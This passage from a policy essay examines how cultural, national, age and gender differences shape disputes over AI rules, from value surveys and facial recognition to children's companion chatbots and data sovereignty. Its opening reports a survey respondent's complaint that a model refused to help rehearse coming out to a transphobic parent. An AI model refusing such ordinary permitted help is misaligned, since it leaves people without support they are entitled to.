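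The division over guardrails is partly empirical, though Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe it as purely moral. One respondent complained that a model had refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. That refusal was presumably meant to protect people, and whether such refusals do protect them is an empirical question. If they do more harm than good, many supporters of guardrails would want different ones. But evidence won't persuade someone who thinks adults are entitled to any information they ask for, whatever they do with it.

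People disagree more over basic values outside AI. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 40 countries about moral issues in 2013, more than nine in ten respondents in Ghana, Egypt and Jordan called homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with fewer than one in ten in Spain and Germany. A companion AI that encourages a gay teenager to accept himself would treat him well by the standards of most Spaniards and badly by those of most Ghanaians. Drafters in the two countries could agree on the wording of a definition of "wellbeing" and on the facts of the teenager's life, and still disagree about what the software should tell him.

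### Differences within countries

People often speak of "Chinese values" or "European values" as if most people there shared them, an assumption psychologists have tested with surveys. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguished ten types of values, such as security, achievement, tradition and self-direction, and examined evidence from 44 countries. On his theory, people everywhere recognise the same types but rank them differently, because pursuing one can conflict with pursuing another. Someone who values both tradition and self-direction has to choose between them when her parents disapprove of her career.

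Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how much these rankings vary between countries and within them. They used three sets of surveys: one of 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, one of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and one of 84,887 people in 62 countries. The last two used representative samples, and each set measured values differently. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines people's values. Values concerning autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere.

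Researchers can measure such differences by dividing the total variation in people's answers into two parts:

share between countries = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The share of variation that lies between countries can range from 0, when every country has the same average, to 1, when everyone within a country gives the same answer. Suppose the share for some value is 10 percent, and one country's average is one standard deviation above the mean of all country averages while another's is one standard deviation below. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country will care more about that value than a random person from the second only about 68 percent of the time, so nationality is an unreliable guide to a person's values even when two countries differ noticeably.

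Later work supports the general conclusion. In "Does Country Equate with Culture?" (2016), Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman combined 558 studies of cultural values and estimated that about 80 percent of the variation lay within countries. They suggested it might make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries. The survey on AI tentatively supports this idea. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, while Latin Americans were about 13 points less likely. Men were about 12 points less likely to ask for a helpful and friendly AI. Gender, education and region predicted answers more consistently than age did.

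Those results are exploratory. The researchers tested many characteristics against many values without first predicting the results, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The sample also had limited coverage outside rich countries, and the researchers report respondents from only one African and two South American countries. The results are better evidence that people within a region disagree than of what people in any region want.

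In the Moral Machine, age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to people's choices, but people in the same country could still disagree. Two Japanese women of the same age and income, for example, can give opposite answers for reasons that neither age nor income explains. Similarly, if about 35 percent of the Australians in Carroll and colleagues' study were ethically disengaged and about 36 percent of the Chinese were not, both countries had large minorities who chose more like the other country's majority.

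Differences between countries still matter. A small difference in averages can change which side has a majority, and the resulting law applies to everyone. Broad questions about values may also hide disagreement, since people who all consider relationships important can disagree about which ones are acceptable. The Pew survey found very large gaps between countries on this more specific kind of question.

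A government that appeals to "our culture's values" could mean the average view, the majority view, or the view that its schools and officials promote. The average view may describe hardly anyone. If half a country wants strict guardrails on AI and the other half wants none, the average is moderate guardrails, which nobody wants. The majority view is one that people actually hold, but those who reject it belong to the culture too. A regulator may have good reasons to write the majority's view into law, but she can't claim to be simply recording what her people believe.

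Fischer and Schwartz found one possible exception: conformity was the only kind of value that people in a culture seemed likely to share. In Schwartz's theory, it covers being obedient and polite and avoiding actions that would upset others. If the loan applicant's brother thinks she should have asked the family first, their neighbours may well agree with him, even if she doesn't. They would probably agree less with each other about privacy or achievement.

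## Individual and collective priorities

Two people can both put the good of a group before an individual's claim but have different groups in mind. People might call the loan applicant's brother a collectivist for thinking that she should have asked the family first, and they might say the same of a minister who wants citizens to accept cameras for the good of the nation. But the brother may hate the cameras, and the minister probably doesn't care whether the applicant consulted her family.

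### Four kinds of collectivism

The minister believes citizens should accept the government's judgement of the common good, even when this somewhat harms their own interests. A government that takes this view could let hospitals train AI on patients' records without asking the patients, as long as the country benefits.

The brother is thinking of duty to family. Some countries write this duty into law. Under Singapore's Maintenance of Parents Act of 1995, people aged 60 or over who cannot support themselves can claim maintenance from their children. A credit-scoring rule that respected this duty would count the money a borrower sends her parents as a fixed obligation, not as spending she could cut.

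Loyalty to family can conflict with obedience to the state. In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) illustrated this with a story about Confucius. A governor boasted of a man so honest that he had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that among his people fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that there was integrity in that. Someone who shares this view would presumably object to a home assistant that reported its owner's son to the police.

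Ubuntu, a southern African tradition of thought, is more about what a person is than about whom people should obey. Sabelo Mhlambi applied it to AI in a 2020 paper. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), the central idea is that people become persons through their relations with each other, not through being rational. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) reports Mhlambi's conclusion that the harms of automated decisions are fundamentally violations of this relational personhood. A regulator who agreed would ask whether a scoring system cuts people off from their communities, as well as whether its scores are accurate.

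Ubuntu is also relevant to whether people or AI should do a job. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* suggests that AI care for the elderly may be more controversial in Africa than elsewhere, because looking after old people builds the carer's own moral personhood. AI that helps relatives care for someone at home could be welcome for the same reason.

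In "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz proposed a more exact version of Ubuntu, in which acts are right if they promote a shared identity among people who wish each other well. He later argued that people have dignity because they are capable of such relationships. This protects individuals from their communities, since a village that drives out an awkward member fails to respect her capacity for these relationships.

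Confucian role ethics, which Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont developed, is also relational but more specific about duties. On their account, a person is the sum of the roles she lives, such as daughter, teacher and neighbour, and the people in each relationship owe duties to each other. A company selling an AI tutor might therefore owe its students what a teacher owes them, including unwelcome criticism.

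Finally, some rights belong to a group as a whole. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage, including genetic resources and oral traditions. Supporters of "Indigenous data sovereignty" extend this control to data about a people and its land. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under a rule based on these principles, a developer would need a people's permission to train a model on recordings in their language, even if anyone could download them. Such a right also binds governments, so it can conflict directly with the minister's view.

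### The "Asian values" argument

In the spring of 1993, ministers from Asian states met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights. Their declaration, which HURIGHTS Osaka reproduces as the *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), contains most of an argument that governments still use:

1. Human rights are universal, but people must consider them in light of "national and regional particularities" and of different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds.
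2. Economic and social rights matter as much as civil and political ones, and poverty is a major obstacle to enjoying any of them.
3. States have the primary responsibility for protecting rights, and every country may determine its own political system.
4. Other countries should therefore not use human rights as an instrument of political pressure or as a condition for aid.

Defenders of "Asian values" added the premise that Asians care less about freedom, which the ministers had not claimed. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, contrasted East Asian ideas of society and government with Western ones, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". Lee also credited authoritarian government with economic success. If he was right, the second premise becomes a reason to restrict civil liberties, because the restrictions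 would help end poverty.

Most of the premises are reasonable taken separately, but the step from culture to government is weak. Even if culture should affect how a right applies, it is not obvious that a minister should decide what the culture requires. The ministers also agreed that "no violation of human rights can be justified", which weakens any attempt to use their declaration as an excuse for violations. They limited self-determination to peoples under colonial or alien domination and foreign occupation, and added that it must not undermine a state's territorial integrity. The declaration would therefore give little help to an Indigenous people seeking control of its data from an Asian government.

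Sen disputed both the economics and the history. He found no general evidence that authoritarian rule promotes growth. South Korea and China had grown quickly, but so had democratic Botswana, and open markets, land reform and good schools don't require a dictatorship. Later evidence weakens Lee's case further. In "Democracy Does Cause Growth" (2019), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent in the long run.

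On the history, Sen replied that about 60 percent of humanity lives in Asia and that no set of values distinguishes all these people from everyone else. He separated the modern idea of liberty into parts, such as valuing freedom and believing that everyone should have it equally. Aristotle valued freedom but denied it to women and slaves. The Indian emperor Ashoka, in the third century BC, wanted tolerance for everyone, including the forest tribes. In the 1590s, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that anyone could change religion, while the Inquisition was active in Europe. Even Confucius, when asked how to serve a prince, advised telling him the truth "even if it offends him".

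These examples refute the claim that freedom is foreign to Asia, but they are weak evidence about what Asians want now. A defender of Lee could accept that Ashoka was tolerant and still argue that most Singaporeans prefer order.

Sen's better argument, which does not depend on history, is that the people who lose their liberties are Asians, and neither Western hypocrisy nor colonial guilt gives their governments a right to take those liberties away. Many Asian activists agreed. In the *Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998; also on HURIGHTS Osaka's website), they called official theories of Asian values "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism. Like governments, activists don't automatically speak for a culture, but their dissent shows that people at home disputed the governments' account.

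### The communitarian answer

Communitarian philosophers can accept that governments are not cultures and still deny that individuals come first. Michael Sandel argued in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) that liberals imagine a self that exists before its attachments and chooses among them. In his view, people find themselves with parents, a language and often a faith, and could not say who they were without them. Charles Taylor added that some goods are irreducibly shared. In "The Politics of Recognition" (1992), he defended Quebec's aim of ensuring that future generations would still speak French. No individual can secure that just by speaking French, so Quebec restricted some individual choices, such as which schools children could attend.

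Taylor's argument is a serious reply to people who count only individual preferences. It doesn't support the spokesman's claim about the state's rights, because Taylor was defending a living language and a society that could debate its laws openly. He also insisted that certain fundamental liberties must be protected from the majority. Critics usually object that someone has to define the community's good, and those who do tend to be its older and more powerful members.

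Amitai Etzioni turned communitarianism into a test for privacy rules in *The Limits of Privacy* (1999). Under this test, a government should limit privacy only if it faces a well-documented and serious threat, and it should first look for means that don't affect privacy. If it finds none, it should intrude as little as possible and address any harmful side effects. A regulator can apply the test to surveillance cameras without adopting a theory of the self.

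### Facial recognition in public

Police use live facial recognition cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. In London, 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026 led to 44 arrests, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces over two years and made 117 arrests. That is nearly 39,000 scans per arrest in London and about 19,000 in Essex. The figures leave out any crimes the cameras deterred, and they must count some people many times.

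Someone who puts the individual first will object that the police search thousands of people they don't suspect in order to find one they do. The EU's AI Act partly reflects this view. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. Someone who defers to the state will support the cameras if the government thinks they make the country safer. Duty to family is a reason not to make a mother identify her son from the footage, but not a reason to oppose the cameras themselves. Since 2013, China's criminal procedure law has similarly barred courts from forcing a defendant's spouse, parents or children to appear as witnesses.

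Under Etzioni's test, police could probably use a camera to look for a murderer, as long as they deleted everyone else's face at once, but not to look for shoplifters. The test is harder to apply to protests. In May 2026, London's police used live facial recognition in a protest operation for the first time, at a march organised by the far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson. People can only protest together, so if cameras keep some of them at home, the loss is collective as well as individual. An Ubuntu thinker would have the same worry about a neighbourhood where people stopped gathering. Group rights are less helpful here. Facial recognition has historically misidentified Black women more often than others, but Black Londoners have no council that could grant or refuse the police permission to use it.

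In Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, 64 percent of the British public supported government plans for 40 new facial recognition vans and 17 percent opposed them. Support may depend on conditions that a short poll question leaves out. Most of the groups at a workshop described in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) accepted the technology only for serious crimes, not for offences such as using cannabis. They also wanted checks for racial bias and for bias in who is on the watchlist.

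Older surveys seem to fit the idea that collectivist countries accept more surveillance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which 67 percent of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition, compared with 50 percent of Americans, 48 percent of Britons and 38 percent of Germans. But few people anywhere were absolutely opposed. In Ipsos' *Global citizens OK with government use of AI and facial recognition*, also from 2019, 24 percent of Germans, 9 percent of South Koreans and 6 percent of Peruvians wanted to ban government use of AI and facial recognition altogether.

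A newer survey points to other explanations. *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) reports how 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, rated the appropriateness of six police uses of AI in January 2026, among them live facial recognition and crime prediction. People who thought AI beneficial were much more supportive, and trust in institutions and concerns about security also mattered. Support was lower in Germany than in other countries, which Jungherr plausibly connects with Germans' weaker belief that technology makes a nation successful. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used the same survey to study military AI and found only moderate differences between countries.

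None of the predictors Jungherr lists measures collectivism, so he cannot rule it out. Jin, Guo and Lu (2024), in *Comparing public support for digital surveillance policies in 50 countries*, found consistent effects of cultural factors among 75,721 people. In *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), however, Chinese respondents accepted AI traffic surveillance more readily than Europeans and Americans did, but there was no such difference for conventional traffic surveillance. If deference to the state alone explained this result, Chinese respondents should have been more accepting of conventional surveillance too, so enthusiasm for AI explains the pattern better. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise police technology in a survey, which would make support look higher than it is.

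### When one member consents and the group refuses

Data protection law usually treats consent as an individual's decision about her own data. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains that Ubuntu writers object to this because data are relational, meaning that one person's data affect other people. For example, a woman who publishes her genome also reveals a good deal about her brother, and a study of a few people's genomes can lead to claims about their whole community.

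In 2010, *Nature* published a study of the DNA of four San men from Namibia. Each man had consented, and ethics committees had approved the work, but San leaders complained that nobody had asked them, and they found parts of the published material insulting. In 2017, San organisations issued their own code of research ethics, which requires researchers to follow a process managed by the San Council.

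Language data raise the same problem. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from volunteers in 2018 and used it to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. Suppose a speaker of another small language wants to sell a company 100 hours of her own speech to train a model, and her people's council refuses permission.

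| View | Whose answer counts | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | The speaker's | Buy and use the recordings |
| Deference to the state | The national government's | Whatever the government permits, even if the speaker and the council both object |
| Duty to family | The speaker's, with a say for her relatives | Use the recordings, but perhaps not her family's stories |
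| Ubuntu or role ethics | No one person's | Wait while the speaker and her community try to agree |
| Group rights | The council's | Nothing, although the speaker is willing |

The relational answer has no obvious rule for resolving a deadlock, so it is attractive only until talks fail. Under Metz's idea of dignity, it would at least be wrong for the community to bully a dissenter into agreeing.

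In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished external protections, which a group seeks against decisions by outsiders, from internal restrictions, which it imposes on its own members. He thought liberals should often accept the protections but reject restrictions on members' basic liberties. By this standard, the council may forbid the company to build the model but may not punish the speaker for talking to it. Protections and restrictions can't be fully separated, since a ban on buying also prevents her from selling.

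The council has a good case if the company wants to sell a product that represents the whole people. The speaker did not make the language alone, and a cheap, inaccurate model could displace the community's own teachers. The council would have a poor case against a novel she wrote in the same language. Its case is weaker still if she has a rare hereditary disease and wants an AI system to diagnose it by analysing her genome. A rule could allow that analysis but require the council's permission before anyone used her DNA to study her people.

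### Testing AI advice against national values

People also ask AI models for advice about disputes with their families. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas he wrote, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. He posed them for users from ten countries, in English and in local languages, with and without a sentence stating the user's country.

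Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then matched each dilemma to a question in the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs, and converted each country's average answer to the same range:

survey score = 1 + 4 × (average answer − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

He subtracted this from the advice's score, so a positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the country's survey answers. The average gap was +0.76. The table shows three countries, with scores averaged over the ten dilemmas.

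| Country | Advice score | Survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.82 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models impose Western individualism on Nigerians and Indians but apply an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded. Yet Nigerian and Japanese users received advice with quite similar scores. The gap between advice and survey scores differs between the two countries, but about nine tenths of that difference comes from the survey scores, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether those scores are sound.

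Most of the World Values Survey questions that Jeripity Venkata uses don't appear to measure what he says they do. He uses question 71 to measure attitudes to authority, but it asks how much confidence people have in their government. The question he uses for divorce asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, the one for gender roles asks about confidence in universities, and the one for obedience asks whether men make better business executives than women. Only the question about religion matches its label, and it covers just two of the ten dilemmas.

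These are probably more than labelling mistakes, because on question 71 China has the most collectivist score possible and Mexico the most individualist, which makes more sense for trust in government than for general attitudes to authority. The extreme scores are also a problem. Under the formula, Japan could score exactly 5.00 on "divorce" only if every Japanese respondent had given the same extreme answer. Jeripity Venkata may instead have scaled countries against each other. A 5 would then mean "highest of the countries compared", and he could not sensibly subtract it from a score on which 5 means "strongly individualist".

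The advice scores are more informative, but the AI judges that gave them knew each user's country and may share the tested models' biases. One judge rated the advice at about 4.5 out of 5 for promoting personal autonomy. The models changed their advice when users named their country, usually making it less individualist. They mostly advised caution about challenging a manager.

Even an accurate survey average would be a doubtful standard for judging an AI model's advice, because the people in the dilemmas already want to resist their families. One hates the degree her parents chose, and another doesn't want to give up her career for her husband. Even if most Nigerians would side with the husband, she evidently doesn't, and a model that deferred to the average would side with him because of her nationality. In another dilemma, a doctor has recommended therapy for the user's severe anxiety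 but the family considers therapy shameful, and advice that matched a national dislike of it could leave the user ill.

The survey question on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents is better suited to the dilemma about leaving ageing parents. Researchers could also ask people in each country who have faced such choices which answers helped them. That might well reveal a real individualist bias, for instance if the models treat a daughter's wish to stay near her parents as a failure to assert herself. An AI model could avoid some of this bias by asking her what she thinks she owes her parents before giving advice.

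## Age and gender

Unlike adults, children often can't ignore advice from an AI model or their parents, and they can't vote on the rules meant to protect them from either. Older people can vote, but they rarely design the software that companies and governments use on them. Women hold only about 27 percent of the seats in the world's national parliaments. Much of the work of defining good treatment for these groups is therefore done by other people, who don't always consult them first.

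### Protecting children and listening to them

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, and every UN member except the United States has ratified it. Under Article 3, courts, officials and lawmakers must treat a child's best interests as "a primary consideration" in any action that concerns her. Under Article 12, a child who can form her own views may express them on all matters that affect her, and adults must give those views "due weight" according to her age and maturity.

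Neither article settles how to decide when the two conflict. The child's best interests are "a primary consideration", which leaves room for others, whereas in adoption cases the treaty makes them "the paramount consideration". She is entitled to be heard and to have her views given due weight, but she cannot veto a decision. Parents have the main responsibility for raising her, but their guidance must suit her "evolving capacities", so they should have less control as she matures.

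Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion AI every night about her parents' divorce. She finds it comforting, but her mother worries that she has stopped confiding in anyone else. An official who cares most about protection might cite the Convention to side with the mother, while one who cares most about the girl's own view might cite it to leave her alone.

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them, so they must not close off choices she will want to make later. His argument supports stopping a company from making the girl dependent on its product, since that could leave her with fewer choices at 25, but it gives little support for stopping her from asking the software questions that her mother dislikes.

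The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, tried to reduce the conflict in *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* (2021). It wants anyone who assesses a child's best interests online to consider all her rights, including her rights to seek information and to be heard, and to disclose the criteria used. Disclosure gives the girl something specific to object to, although an adult still makes the assessment.

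UN texts differ on when a child may consent to the use of her data. The general comment allows either the child or a parent to consent, depending on the child's age and capacity. In November 2025, the same committee joined UNICEF (the UN children's agency) and others in signing ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025). The statement recommends that AI systems obtain consent from "parents or other caregivers" before processing children's data, and does not mention the child's consent. Taken literally, this would require a 17-year-old to get a parent's or caregiver's permission to ask a chatbot about contraception. The signatories probably didn't intend this, because they refer to children's evolving capacities elsewhere, but a cautious company could easily read the recommendation that way.

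Children have had some part in writing these texts. The committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries, one of whom wanted "clarity about what really happens with my data". It then asked states to ban the commercial profiling of children of any age. Privacy campaigners wanted that too, so it is hard to tell how much the children influenced the decision. An expert group advised on the third edition of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, published in 2025, while children and caregivers in twelve countries took part in a study for it. Taking part in a study is a weaker role than giving advice, because the researchers choose the questions. The guidance has ten requirements, including safety, support for children's best interests and inclusion "of and for children".

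Some critics doubt that children should have a larger role. Leiden Law Blog's *Growing up with AI* argues that children can't properly assess the risks of robots, and that parents may see only the benefits. This argument is convincing for hidden risks, such as what a company does with recordings of a child's voice, but less so for how a product feels to use. A 12-year-old, for example, knows better than a committee whether she reads the warnings or dismisses them.

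### Who decides about AI companions

UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) points out that few jurisdictions have rules specifically for chatbots. The jurisdictions that have such rules differ on who makes the decision about the 15-year-old.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. According to the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, a company that knows a user is a minor must tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that companies must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors, prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and report each year how many users they referred to crisis services. The law gives parents no formal role. Companies also have little reason to find out a user's age, because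 their duties towards minors depend on what they know. Another California law passed in 2025 should make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know. From January 2027, operating systems must ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, and pass an age range to apps.

On the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways. He feared that it would amount to a total ban on companion chatbots for minors. A supporter of the bill could answer that a company unable to rule out such harm shouldn't be selling to children.

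China's government has taken more of the decision for itself. In April 2026, five departments issued rules on AI that imitates human personalities in ongoing emotional interactions. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. The rules also require safety assessments and measures against addiction, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*.

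"Extreme emotional responses" is a broad phrase. A conversation about divorce can make a 15-year-old cry, and the safest course for the company may be to change the subject, even if crying would do her good. The December 2025 draft also gave parents a role, with a special mode for minors and guardian controls, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The draft would also have required companies to train their models on data consistent with "socialist core values", which would have made the state's idea of a good upbringing part of the product, regardless of what the girl's parents believed.

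Under Italy's AI law of September 2025, children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. Those from 14 to 17, including the 15-year-old, can consent to the use of their own data if the company explains it clearly. This age limit is a rule in Louis Kaplow's terms, so it is easy to apply but wrong for some children. The UN committee notes that children's competence develops "unevenly across areas of skill and activity", and a single age limit cannot reflect that.

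Australia gives parents less say. Since December 2025, children under 16 have not been allowed to hold accounts on the main social media platforms, even with a parent's permission. The ban doesn't cover standalone chatbots. However, separate codes, drafted by industry groups and registered by the online safety regulator, require companies to keep companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with under-18s or encouraging them to harm themselves.

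| Jurisdiction | Who decides for the 15-year-old |
|---|---|
| California | She decides whether to use the companion; the company must add reminders and safeguards if it knows her age |
| China | Regulators decide what the companion may not generate for her |
| Italy | She decides, but a parent would have decided before she turned 14 |
| Australia | She may use the companion, but neither she nor her parents can waive the limits on its content |

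Leaving the decision to parents assumes that they know something about the product. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) found that in ten mostly middle-income countries, 38 percent of internet-using children aged 12 to 17 had used AI, but only 12 percent of their parents had. The surveys ended in early 2025, so both figures are surely higher now. Children whose parents restricted their online activities were less likely to have used AI. UNICEF's researchers describe this as a negative outcome of too much restriction, but some of those parents presumably wanted it, and the survey doesn't show that their children were worse off.

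Age limits have drawbacks even when they work. To keep children out, a company has to check everyone's age, perhaps by scanning faces or identity documents. CADE's *UN calls for stronger safeguards for children* describes a UN brief warning that age restrictions and verification alone are unlikely to protect children adequately, and could threaten their privacy or cut them off from useful services.

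Nobody yet knows whether companion AI makes young people lonelier. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. A ban would help teenagers if the AI keeps them from making friends, but it would take away a source of comfort if they turn to AI because they are already lonely.

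In most countries, young people with AI friends were more likely to give the companionship a medium rating than a high or low one, although almost half of those in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12 percent in Poland. These answers are some evidence that young people can judge such products at least partly. They are weaker evidence about 15-year-olds, because many of the respondents were adults.

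### Older people

China's draft rules would also have banned companies from simulating family relationships for elderly users, which under Chinese law generally means people aged 60 or over. The widow who pays for an imitation of her husband could therefore have lost it when she turned 60. Latham & Watkins reports that the final rules also include heightened protections for elderly users.

Older people face special risks. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, more than any other age group, according to the FBI, and scammers can inexpensively clone a grandson's voice to pretend he is in trouble. These risks are a reason to ban deception, but the widow knows she is buying an imitation. A rule that takes it from her because of her age treats her as less capable than a younger widow.

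UN human rights law generally treats adults differently from children, who may have to accept what adults think is good for them. In 2014, the committee that monitors the UN's disability convention rejected "best interests" as a standard for decisions about adults. The committee said that if nobody can find out what a disabled adult wants, those supporting her should follow the best interpretation of her "will and preferences". By that standard, even a woman with dementia has a claim to what she would have chosen.

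Age is also a crude measure of vulnerability. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's final rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and suggest considering people's mental state as well. The protections would then cover a depressed man of 40 but not a cheerful woman of 75. But companies would have to assess their customers' mental health, which is more intrusive than asking for a date of birth.

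Older people may be at greater risk from AI systems built without them. In 2021, Joon Sung Park and colleagues examined 92 collections of face images that developers use to train and test AI. Only 24 included any information about age. Five were documented as including people over 65, and one as including people over 85. A developer can't check whether software works for 85-year-olds if the test images include none or have no recorded ages.

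Employers have also excluded older people deliberately. The tutoring company iTutorGroup programmed its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. One applicant was rejected, then sent the same application with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. An explicit age cutoff is easy to prove once somebody finds it. The claim against Workday, which sells recruitment software to thousands of employers, is harder to prove because the plaintiff argues that its AI disadvantages applicants over 40 without any stated age limit. Workday denies this. A federal judge allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action in May 2025.

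No UN treaty deals specifically with older people's rights. A UN working group discussed the subject from 2010 to 2024, and in April 2025 the Human Rights Council set up a new group to draft a binding treaty. Supporters argue that existing treaties barely mention old age, so officials overlook it. Sceptical governments long replied that older people already have the same rights as everyone else and need better enforcement. Both points are fair, but a treaty could specify when protecting an older person becomes an insult to her, which better enforcement can't do. If the drafters copy the language of children's rights, they will make that problem worse.

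### Accepting women's rights with exceptions

Women already have such a treaty, the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), which the UN adopted in 1979 and 189 states have joined. But governments can accept a principle and still dispute its applications. Dozens of states joined CEDAW with reservations, which are formal statements that a state does not accept part of a treaty. Many of these concern only how to settle disputes between states, but others exclude much of what the treaty is meant to achieve.

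Saudi Arabia declared that it was not obliged to observe any term that contradicts Islamic law. India accepted equality in marriage and the duty to change customs that harm women, but only in line with its policy of not interfering in a community's personal affairs "without its initiative and consent". This doesn't specify who consents for the community, and it might be a council of older men. Spain and the United Kingdom, both monarchies, made an exception for succession to the throne.

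CEDAW forbids reservations incompatible with its object and purpose, but no court automatically strikes them out. Several European states objected to Saudi Arabia's reservation but still treated the country as a party to the treaty. The committee that monitors CEDAW keeps pressing governments to withdraw reservations, sometimes successfully. Morocco withdrew its reservations on equality in marriage in 2011.

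A reservation about the family can weaken rights that a state has accepted. Article 13 gives women an equal right to bank loans, and few governments object to it. Article 16 gives spouses equal rights to own and manage property. If a state accepts Article 13 but excludes Article 16, a married woman can apply for a loan on equal terms but may have nothing in her own name to offer as security. Software that assesses loan applications would then give her a lower score, which would be accurate but would result from a law that the treaty was supposed to change.

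Governments don't need reservations to AI principles, because the principles are vague enough that each government can interpret them to exclude what it dislikes. This is worse than a formal reservation in one respect, because a government that supports "fairness" in AI but thinks it has no bearing on family law never has to say so. Saudi Arabia's reservation is a public document that other states can object to and Saudi women can cite.

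### "Sex" and "gender"

Governments have also left the word "gender" vague. At the UN's women's conference in Beijing in 1995, delegates who disagreed about its meaning settled on its "ordinary, generally accepted usage", without saying what that was. The gender chapter of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics calls on states to prevent AI from reproducing stereotypes, but the recommendation doesn't define the word either.

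In an executive order of January 2025, US President Trump defined sex as a person's "immutable biological classification as either male or female" and told federal agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender". That July, he issued an order requiring the AI models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In it, he listed "transgenderism" among the concepts that he thought had distorted AI.

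Supporters of such definitions argue that sex is a fact that officials and doctors need to record. The argument is strong in medicine because the normal range for some blood tests differs by sex, and software trained on records that mix sex with gender identity could misread a result. Some feminists add that measuring discrimination against women requires a stable definition of a woman.

Opponents reply that much discrimination has little to do with biology. The loan applicant lost points because she took two years off to care for her father, which people expect of daughters more than of sons. They also argue that ignoring gender identity hides harm to transgender people. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues tested commercial software that labels faces as male or female. The software labelled about 98 percent of women who were not transgender as women,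 but only about 70 percent of transgender men as men. It had no label for people who consider themselves neither.

Whether those labels are mistakes depends on the definition. If software labels a transgender man as a woman, an audit that follows the executive order would find no error, while an audit based on gender identity would count the label against the developer. The statistics can't show which audit a regulator should require.

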